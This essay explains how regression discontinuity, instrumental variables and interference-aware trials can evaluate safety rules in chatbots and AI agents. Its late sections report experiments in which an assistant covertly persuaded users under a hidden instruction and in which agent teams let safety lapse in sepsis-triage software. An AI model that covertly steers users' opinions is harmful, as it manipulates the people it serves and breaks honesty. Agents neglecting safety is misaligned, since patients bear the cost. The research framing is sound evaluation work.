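Regression discontinuity estimates a rule's effect by comparing people just above a cut-off score with people just below it. Software often applies rules at such cut-offs. For example, a companion app might use a classifier to give each user's first message of the day a distress score from 0 to 100. If the score is 70 or more, the chatbot must mention a helpline and encourage the user to contact a friend. Few developers would withhold such a rule from distressed users at random. But the rule applies to a user who scores 70.1 and not to one who scores 69.9, and the two probably differ very little in other ways.

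Let S be the score, c the cut-off and Y an outcome, such as wellbeing a week later. The design estimates

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c] = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s],

which is the jump in the average outcome at the cut-off. The jump equals the rule's effect if average outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with the score. No score has users both with and without the rule, so there is no overlap, and the analyst instead extends the trend on each side up to the cut-off.

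Suppose that wellbeing falls by 0.4 points for each extra point of distress, and that the rule adds 3 points.

| Distress score | Rule | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | Off | 52 |
| Just below 70 | Off | 50 |
| Just above 70 | On | 53 |
| 70 to 80 | On | 51 |

Users in the upper band are more distressed, so comparing the two ten-point bands makes the rule appear to lower wellbeing by 1 point. With one-point bands, the comparison shows a gain of 52.8 − 50.2 = 2.6 points. Fitting a straight line on each side and comparing the lines at 70 gives the correct gain of 3 points.

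The bandwidth is how far from the cut-off the analyst looks. A narrow bandwidth leaves few users to compare, and a wide one can make a curve look like a jump, so analysts usually try several. freeCodeCamp's programming tutorial *Gen AI product experimentation with regression discontinuity design* does so with 50,000 synthetic users. Its simulated router sends a query to a premium model when a confidence score is below 0.85, which raises task completion by 6 percentage points. As the bandwidth widened from 0.05 to 0.20, the estimates stayed between 5.5 and 6.4 points, and the standard error fell from 1.8 to 1.1. This is a good check of the code but a weak test of the method, because the data contain no confounding and simply comparing everyone on the two models gives 6.3 points.

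### Threats at the cut-off

The comparison fails if people can control precisely which side of the cut-off they land on. Users who dislike being sent to a helpline might learn which words trigger the referral and reword their messages to score 69. The group just below the cut-off would then contain unusually many people who reject advice. Analysts check for this by testing whether the number of people changes abruptly at the cut-off, often with a test that Justin McCrary proposed in 2008.

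The comparison at the cut-off is still valid if people have only partial control over their scores. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) gives the example of a test score that decides college enrolment and depends on both a student's effort and chance. According to the paper, however, the position of the threshold may itself affect how hard students work. Similarly, if the app lowered its cut-off to 60, users might write differently, and the jump at 70 would then not predict the effect of the change.

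Another danger is a second rule with the same cut-off. Caliendo's 2018 slides for EU officials, *An Introduction to Counterfactual Impact Evaluation*, list this among the method's main pitfalls. If a score of 70 also alerts a human moderator, the jump measures the combined effect of the alert and the rule. If the alert was in place before the rule, an analyst can subtract the jump that already existed. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) uses this approach. Students got either proactive or reactive human help, depending on which side of the median their earlier performance fell. The analysis subtracts any jump already present in the autumn, when the students had only AI tutoring.

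Even a sound estimate applies only near the cut-off. The helpline rule might add 3 points for users who score 70, but much more or nothing for those who score 95. The estimate also can't show whether to extend the rule to users who score 20.

Many cut-offs are not strict. Caliendo describes a study by Becker, Egger and Ehrlich of EU regions that qualified for extra funding if their GDP per head was below 75 per cent of the EU average. Some governments negotiated exceptions, so the probability of funding jumped at the cut-off, but not from 0 to 1. In such a "fuzzy" design, the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of treatment. Suppose the helpline rule applied to 10 per cent of users just below the cut-off of 70 and 90 per cent just above it, a jump of 80 percentage points. If wellbeing jumped by 2.4 points, the rule's estimated effect would be 2.4/0.8 = 3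 points.

### Automated moderation on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) is a close precedent from outside chatbots. It examines whether removing a rule-breaking Facebook comment changes how people behave afterwards. A randomised trial would have meant leaving harmful comments up, but Facebook already scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the policy on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and above a higher one it deleted them and warned their authors.

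The researchers used 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adults in the United States posted between June and August 2022. For each user, they found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, then counted the user's later comments and how many of them Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for each thread that contained such a comment. The design was fuzzy because users could report comments that scored below the threshold, and other systems could exempt some that scored above it.

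| Outcome after a deletion | Average just below the threshold | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, next 7 days: comments posted | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days: comments hidden or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Threads of up to 20 comments: later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| Threads of up to 20 comments: later comments hidden or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |

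Part of the fall in rule-breaking came from people posting less. But among first-time offenders, comments fell by about a third while hidden or deleted comments fell by half, so a smaller share of their comments also seems to have broken the rules. In the shorter threads, other people broke the rules less too, with the effect still at −0.88 after excluding the original author's comments.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deleting comments deterred users from breaking rules but did not deter them from commenting in the longer run. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Over 28 days, hidden or deleted comments fell by 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29). The estimated change in all comments was −2.0, but its interval runs from −10.1 to +6.1, so a lasting fall in activity remains quite possible.

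The checks support the design. The researchers found no sign of sorting at the thresholds, and the results were similar with moderately wider or narrower bandwidths. They also repeated the analysis on behaviour before the comment, which moderation could not have affected, and found no significant jumps.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author or the thread, even though the sample of first-time offenders was over four times as large as the one for deletion. Hiding might still work at a different threshold. Because Facebook already hid comments that scored just below the deletion threshold, the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing. The measured effect of deletion also includes the effect of the warning. The outcome depends on Facebook's own moderation, so a user who learned to word threats in ways that it missed would count as having improved.

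### Age prediction and safety routing in chatbots

No one appears to have published a regression discontinuity study of safety routing or age prediction in a real chatbot, although both kinds of system are in use. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. By October 2025, it was sending some of them to GPT-5 Instant instead, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). If a cut-off score triggers the switch, any jump in outcomes at the cut-off would show the effect of changing the model, not of any single rule.

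OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the user's stated age and the times of day they are active. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, or the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT restricts content such as violent roleplay and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI could compare accounts just on either side of its cut-off, but the result would be hard to interpret because, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, several safeguards and feature limits begin together and adverts stop. Adults can also leave the teen version by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document, and those who do probably differ from those who don't. An analyst should therefore group every account by its first prediction, even if the user later verifies their age.

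The predictions also change over time, partly because of what users talk about, which the safeguards may influence. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) analyses this problem for hospital alerts. Hospitals score patients repeatedly, and some evaluations use each patient's highest score.

The same could happen in the companion app if it scored every message and recorded each user's highest score. Suppose two users would both write a second message that scores 85 without the rule. The first user's opening message scores 70, which triggers the rule and calms them, so their second message scores only 60 and their recorded score is 70. The other user's opening message scores 69, so the rule doesn't apply yet. Their second message scores 85, which becomes their recorded score. People heading for severe distress therefore appear just above the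 cut-off but not just below it, which makes the rule look worse than it is.

In one of Hait's examples, an alert that lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points appears to raise it by 1 point. Using a narrower bandwidth doesn't fix this. Checking for a jump in the number of people at the cut-off can also miss the problem if the alert raises some later scores and lowers others, because these changes can cancel out. Using each patient's first score solves the problem, because no alert could have affected it. In the example, half of the patients who first score just below the cut-off get an alert later, so the jump in outcomes is only −2 points. Dividing by 0.5, the difference in the share of patients who ever get an alert, gives the true effect of −4 points. This assumes that early and late alerts work equally well.

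Research on safeguards for teenagers has relied on simulation instead. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot APIs, about half with a prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and asked for extra care. No real teenager took part, so the study measures only the chatbots' behaviour.

### A random prompt as a nudge

Dividing by the jump in treatment also works when a developer can randomise a prompt but can't make the model follow it. The random assignment is then an instrumental variable, something that nudges people or systems towards a treatment without fully determining whether they receive it.

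Suppose a company randomly gives half its pupils a tutor whose prompt contains the hints rule. Each pupil has one conversation and then takes a test. The tutor gives only hints in 70 per cent of conversations with the rule and 20 per cent without it, and average scores are 60 and 57.5. The intention-to-treat effect is 2.5 points. Let Z be 1 for pupils assigned the rule, and D be 1 if the tutor gives only hints. The effect of the behaviour is

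(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]) = 2.5/0.5 = 5.

The following invented breakdown shows why.

| What the tutor would do | Share of conversations | Score with the rule | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only hints either way | 20% | 70 | 70 |
| Give only hints if the prompt has the rule | 50% | 62 | 57 |
| Give answers either way | 30% | 50 | 50 |
| All conversations | 100% | 60 | 57.5 |

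The prompt changes the tutor's behaviour in only half of the conversations, so the 5-point gain in those conversations becomes 2.5 points in the overall average. Economists call the 5 points a local average treatment effect. The formula works even though nobody can tell which row a particular pupil belongs to. By contrast, a simple comparison among pupils with the rule would suggest that hints add 14.3 points, because those who got only hints average 64.3 and the others 50.

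The calculation needs four assumptions:

- Relevance: the prompt changes how often the tutor gives only hints.
- Independence: the assignment is unrelated to how pupils would behave or score, which randomisation ensures.
- Exclusion: the prompt affects scores only by changing whether the tutor gives only hints.
- Monotonicity: the prompt never makes the tutor give answers where it would otherwise have given only hints.

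An evaluator can check relevance directly, and it has to be strong. With 1,000 pupils in each group and a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error is about 1.3 for the 2.5 points and about 2.6 for the 5 points. If the rule raised compliance only from 20 to 25 per cent, that second margin would be about 26 points.

Monotonicity could fail if the rule provoked some pupils into begging until the tutor gave in. Suppose the rule produces hints in 60 per cent of conversations and prevents them in 10 per cent, so compliance still differs by 50 percentage points. If hints add 5 points in the first group and 15 in the second, the estimate is (0.6 × 5 − 0.1 × 15)/0.5 = 3, which is below the true effect in either group. Replay could show whether the rule ever makes hints less likely in the tutor's first reply, but not whether it does so after pupils start to beg.

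A developer may not be able to use the 5 points to predict the benefit of better compliance. If better training made the tutor give only hints in 95 per cent of conversations, most of the additional hints would go to pupils in the third row, whose benefit from hints might be smaller or larger than 5 points.

### When the prompt changes more than the behaviour

Exclusion is the hardest assumption to defend for a behavioural rule, because a rule's text can also change the tone and length of replies. Suppose the hints rule makes all replies shorter, including those that give the answer, and that this alone adds 1 point to every pupil's score. The hints then account for only 1.5 of the 2.5 points, and their true effect is 1.5/0.5 = 3 instead of 5. If δ is the direct effect of the text and g is the difference in compliance, the error is

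δ/g = 1/0.5 = 2 points.

With a compliance difference of 0.1, the same direct effect would cause an error of 10 points. A neutral control prompt that also shortens replies would reduce this error.

A yes-or-no measure of compliance causes a similar error. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) tested software that recommends which Swiss canton a refugee should live in. Its analysis uses the random assignment as an instrument for living in the recommended canton. But the assignment could move someone between two cantons, neither of them recommended. The compliance measure would record no change, although the move could affect the person's chances of finding work. Likewise, the hints rule might lead a tutor to give two hints and then the answer, instead of giving the answer at once. A yes-or-no measure of "only hints" would count both as failures,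 even if the pupil learned more when given the hints first.

*The GPT Surprise* (2024) used the offer of GPT-4 in a large online coding class as an instrument for GPT-4 use. Exam scores appeared to rise among students who took up the offer. This estimate assumes that the offer affected scores only through GPT-4 use, which the paper acknowledges can't be verified. The results give a reason to doubt that assumption, because the offer reduced overall engagement with the course. If the offer discouraged some students who never used GPT-4, it affected them by some means other than GPT-4 use.

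An evaluator who doubts exclusion can report a range. If tone and length change scores by at most 1 point in either direction, the effect of hints lies between (2.5 − 1)/0.5 = 3 and (2.5 + 1)/0.5 = 7, apart from sampling error. *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (Kédagni, Wu and Cui, 2024) derives formal bounds for cases where either exclusion or monotonicity fails but assignment is still random.

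### Algorithms as natural experiments

Real software may combine several scores and some random choices. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) shows how to learn from all of these at once. An algorithm that decides only from recorded inputs can't respond to anything hidden about the user. So any variation in its decisions among users with the same inputs is random, and among users with nearly the same inputs it is close to random.

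The method uses an "approximate propensity score", which is the average probability that the algorithm would recommend the treatment to people with almost identical inputs. With a single cut-off, the score is 0 for people well below it, 1 for people well above it and 0.5 for people at the cut-off. Where the algorithm chooses at random, the score is the probability with which it recommends the treatment. The data can reveal the treatment's effect only for people whose score is strictly between 0 and 1.

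Suppose the companion app switches a rule on when distress is at least 50 and predicted age is below 18. To evaluate it, an analyst would:

1. take each user's two inputs, change them slightly at random and rerun the algorithm, perhaps 1,000 times;
2. record how often the rule switches on, which might be 400 times for a user with a distress score of 51 and a predicted age of 17.9;
3. drop users for whom it always or never switches on;
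4. use the algorithm's real decision as an instrument for getting the rule, adjusting for the share from step 2.

Narita and Yata applied the method to American hospitals that received Covid-19 relief money under an eligibility formula. An ordinary regression gave an estimate of 5.58 more Covid patients per hospital for each extra million dollars. Using eligibility as an instrument without the adjustment gave 3.25 more. With the adjustment, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer, and Narita and Yata conclude that the money had little or no effect. The large positive estimates probably reflected differences between the hospitals that qualified and those that didn't.

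The method requires the analyst to know the algorithm and be able to rerun it, so a retired classifier is a serious obstacle. It is also unclear what would count as a slight change to a chat message. It is easier to vary the scores that the classifier produced, as in the example. If the algorithm's decision affects people in any way other than through the rule, the exclusion assumption fails here too.

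### What a developer has to record

For these methods to work, a developer has to store more than the conversations:

- the exact score behind each decision, including scores that did not trigger the rule, and the user's first score;
- the version of the classifier, the cut-off in force and the dates of any changes;
- everything else that the same cut-off triggers;
- any random choice, with its probability;
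- whether the rule actually reached the model, including overrides such as age verification;
- what the model then did, measured in the same way with and without the rule;
- outcomes for people on both sides of the cut-off.

Outcomes are probably the easiest to overlook, because a safety team has little reason to follow up on users its classifier didn't flag.

A developer that keeps such records could also randomise the rule for borderline scores, for example between 65 and 75, and always apply it above 75. Randomising is easier to justify for borderline users than for users in severe distress, because the developer is least sure that borderline users need the rule. It would also give a more precise estimate than comparing users on either side of a cut-off. In freeCodeCamp's synthetic data, regression discontinuity had a standard error of 1.3 percentage points with the 21,689 users within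 0.10 of the cut-off. Randomising the same users would have given a standard error of at most 0.7 points, so the cut-off design needs nearly four times as many users for the same precision.

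## Do measured effects last, and do they hold when everyone has the rule?

When a developer tests a rule on a small group of users, the test usually lasts a few weeks and uses one version of the model. The rule's effect may be different once all users have it, a year later, or on the next model.

### When users compete

Interference occurs when one person's outcome depends on the rule applied to other people, as when pupils copy answers from classmates or people compete for a fixed number of places.

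Suppose 1,000 pupils apply for 200 scholarships. A new rule requires a chatbot to point out the weaknesses in a pupil's application instead of praising it. Pupils whose chatbot has the rule are 1.5 times as likely to win a scholarship as pupils whose chatbot lacks it.

| Pupils with the rule | Chance with it | Chance without it | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% | |
| One | 30% | 20% | +10 |
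| 500 | 24% | 16% | +8 |
| 980 | 20.1% | 13.4% | +6.7 |
| All 1,000 | 20% | | |

An equally split trial would show a benefit of 8 percentage points. Half of that is a gain for pupils with the rule, whose chance of a scholarship rises from 20 to 24 per cent, and half is a loss for those without it, whose chance falls from 20 to 16 per cent. Giving everyone the rule would not help more pupils win scholarships, because there would still be only 200. Switching the rule off at random for 2 per cent of users would not reveal this either, since it would still show a benefit of 6.7 points.

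Let Y(z, p) be a person's outcome under setting z (1 with the rule, 0 without it) when a share p of all users have the rule. The trial estimates

E[Y(1, p)] − E[Y(0, p)],

but the effect of a full launch, compared with no rule at all, is

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)].

Interference can also make a rule look less useful than it is. If a chatbot encourages lonely users to phone a friend, some of those friends will be in the comparison group and will benefit too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes another reason why small tests often favour the existing system. A new recommendation algorithm may work well only once content creators have adapted to it, and they have little reason to adapt while few users have it. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains that shared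 training data can also cause interference in tests of recommendation systems. A chatbot trial would have this problem if the developer trained one model on feedback from both groups during the trial.

### Randomising whole markets

Researchers can measure interference by randomising at two levels. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a scheme that helped young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly set the share of job seekers who would be offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, then randomly chose who got the offer within each market.

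According to J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, job seekers offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be in work than those in the same area who were not offered it. But the job seekers who were not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to be in long-term work than those in areas with no scheme. The scheme therefore raised the chances of those offered help by only about 0.4 points, and they gained partly by taking jobs their neighbours would otherwise have had. A trial that left out the areas with no scheme would have reported the benefit as 2.5 points.

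This design works only if people compete mainly within their own market. In slides on the trial, *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), the researchers ask whether they defined the labour market correctly, since young graduates may also compete with other kinds of job seeker. Randomising the scholarship rule by city would fail if pupils from every city applied for the same 200 places.

Randomising whole markets also makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose a million users live in 50 equally large cities, and only 0.1 per cent of the variation in their wellbeing lies between cities. Under the formula for school classes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19,999 × 0.001 ≈ 21, so the million users provide as much information as about 48,000 randomised individually. Adding more users in the same cities could never raise this figure above 50/0.001 = 50,000, so the evaluator would need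 more cities to go beyond that.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) compares individual with cluster randomisation on Airbnb. In an experiment on fees, interference biased the individually randomised results, and clustering reduced the bias. In a second experiment, on price suggestions for hosts, interference seemed to account for 54 per cent of the measured effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

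A switchback experiment turns the rule on and off for everyone in a market in randomly chosen periods, so it doesn't need many markets. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) recommends this design for systems whose shared state changes over time, but effects can carry over from one period to the next. It would suit a rule about how agents share computing time better than a rule about hints for pupils, because pupils remember what they learned in earlier periods.

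### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can interfere with one another when they share a budget, a calendar or a piece of software. Researchers can study this more easily than interference between people because they can run the same group of agents repeatedly.

In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Some groups had the same number added to all nine prompts, and others had a different number added to each. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently. With the model Sol, groups that shared a number completed 5.12 jobs on average, and groups with different numbers completed 7.25. Yet the agents chose option A almost equally often, in 160 of 216 requests when the number was shared and 158 of 216 when it was not, so an evaluator who scored each agent's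 choices separately would have missed the difference in completed jobs.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while teams achieved 30 per cent even though their agents could message one another. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 per cent for a single agent and 12 per cent for teams.

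Larger teams did worse partly because fewer of their agents did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The different team sizes used different scenarios, so size may not fully explain the drop, but a developer who tested only small teams could be badly misled about larger ones.

Giving every agent the same instructions sometimes worked very well. In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Paliskara and colleagues told all the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent with Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent with Sonnet 5. Both teams then beat a single agent, which scored 84.3 and 74.2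 per cent respectively. The single agent didn't have the new instructions, so this comparison doesn't show that teams are better under the same rules.

Another of their tests shows why even simulations need a comparator. The researchers reran group orders and bookings in which a team had ignored one user's request, this time with one agent in sole charge of checkout. With Opus 5, 47.4 per cent of these reruns honoured the request, but so did 45.5 per cent of reruns with no change, because many of the original failures were bad luck. Without that comparison, the change would have looked like a large improvement. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1 per cent, which is much better evidence of an effect.

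### A rule for everyone or for one agent

The effect of a safety rule may depend on how many agents have it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how to trade safety against cost.

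With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a manager and eight coders built it than when a single agent did. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. Making one coder responsible, with authority to change anyone's work, was more effective, though not on every model. Teams reliably matched the single agent only when they had both this safety lead and a written safety specification.

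Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the complete system, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to 4 points.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the safety lead, because nobody randomised whether agents tested the system or fixed problems. The language model that labelled these behaviours also had access to each run's outcome. It had instructions not to let the outcomes affect its labels, but if they did, the behaviours would seem to explain more of the gap than they do. In a second task, building a news recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

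### How long and how much

Effects can fade after a trial ends. In the French job scheme, the gains researchers saw after eight months had disappeared after twelve, according to J-PAL. Effects can also grow over time, and a short trial can't show whether a rule's effect will keep growing or has already peaked.

Suppose each week under a rule adds d to an outcome, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. After T weeks, the effect is

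d(1 + r + r² + … + rᵀ⁻¹) = d(1 − rᵀ)/(1 − r).

If a rule adds 0.1 standard deviations (SD) to its effect each week, a one-week trial finds an effect of 0.1 SD, however much of it lasts. If 80 per cent of the accumulated effect survives each week, the total reaches 0.30 SD after four weeks and eventually 0.5 SD. If only 20 per cent survives, the total never exceeds 0.125 SD. Measuring the outcome every week helps to tell these cases apart, as does switching the rule off for some users and following them afterwards. These figures assume that the rule adds the same amount every week, which is unlikely for a break reminder that users learn to ignore.

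The dose, or how much of the behaviour each person receives, can matter as much as duration. In Velez and colleagues' trial of hidden persuasion, eight weeks with the hidden instruction moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95 per cent range −1.6 to 3.7). One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation where the hidden instruction took effect, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

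The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. In their side experiment on social media, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 SD over three weeks. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 SD after three weeks, still more than six times the hidden instruction's effect of 0.034 SD.

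Seven weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the hidden instruction's effect. But each had a margin of error of at least 0.033 SD, about as large as the final effect, so slow growth would have been hard to detect. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The group with more conversations did not seem to change their minds more, but this result was also imprecise, so it is only weak evidence that having more persuasive conversations makes no difference.

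Eight weeks may also be too short to show whether users leave. People whose assistant had the hidden instruction sent about as many messages as the others during the trial, but they were 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using the assistant. If they later switched to another product, the developer's rule would no longer affect them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run by OpenAI and MIT. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

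The trial had about 327 people for each type of voice or text. By the rule of thumb for trials, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was √(16/327) ≈ 0.22 SD, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower this. The trial can't rule out a small effect, or one that takes months to appear. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link with heavier use doesn't show that a rule limiting use would help. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it couldn't compare chatbot use with none.

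In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and isolation and lowered life satisfaction. The experiment had more than 12,000 participants (according to Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*), so it could detect much smaller effects than the OpenAI and MIT trial. It measured the effect of asking people to chat daily, which may differ from the effect of chats that people seek out when they need them.

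Two conditions are too few to show how an effect changes with the dose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, tested several strengths over 20 daily sessions, and fitted a curve to the results. A developer could similarly randomise whether a break reminder appears after one, two or three hours.

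### Moving to another setting

Transporting an effect means using a result from one setting to predict the effect in another. If the settings differ only in their mix of users, an evaluator can reweight the effect on each kind of user to match the new mix. For example, if a hints rule adds 6 points for beginners and 1 for advanced pupils, it adds 5 on average in a trial where 80 per cent of pupils are beginners. In a product where 30 per cent are beginners, it would add only 2.5. This works only if each kind of user responds the same way in both settings and the trial included every kind of user the product has.

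A trial that used only one model can't be recalculated this way for a new model. On the sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents was 59 points with Mythos Preview but about 1 point with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the news recommender, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other four models. Results from an older model or another task would not have predicted these figures. Other rules in the prompt can also change the effect. For example, the invented brevity rule cut the benefit of hints from 5 points to 1.

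The comparator can also change during a trial, as happened in a Facebook experiment. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users randomly assigned a feed with the newest posts first with a control group that kept Facebook's usual algorithm, from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithm's feed, and the paper concluded that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of problems such as growing polarisation.

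During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm, designed to limit misinformation after the US presidential election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these changes could lead readers to conclude wrongly that Facebook's ordinary algorithm curbs misinformation. Using separate data from Meta, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent around the time of the changes.

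The original researchers replied that their results concerned the algorithm in use at the time, that their paper had warned about this, and that their overall conclusions still stood. *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* (Courthouse News) reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. The study's independent observer said that Facebook had announced them publicly but the research team had not discussed them much.

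Both sides have a point. Randomisation still made the comparison between the two feeds fair, because both groups lived through the same election, but the result doesn't automatically apply to an algorithm without the emergency changes. A rough calculation suggests how much they could matter. Suppose they cut the algorithm's share of untrustworthy content by 24 per cent for the last 51 of the 91 days and did not affect the other feed. If that feed's share is set at 100, the algorithm's average was 59.1, and without the changes it would have been

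59.1 / (40/91 + 0.76 × 51/91) ≈ 68.

The algorithm's advantage would then have been about 32 per cent instead of 41. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The 24 per cent also comes from a before-and-after comparison, so a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the effect of the changes.

Bagchi and colleagues point out that the researchers had preregistered their experiment, while platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. A trial of a chatbot rule could have the same problem if the developer rewrote other parts of the system prompt halfway through. If researchers had a dated record of every change in both groups, they could estimate the rule's effect separately before and after the rewrite.
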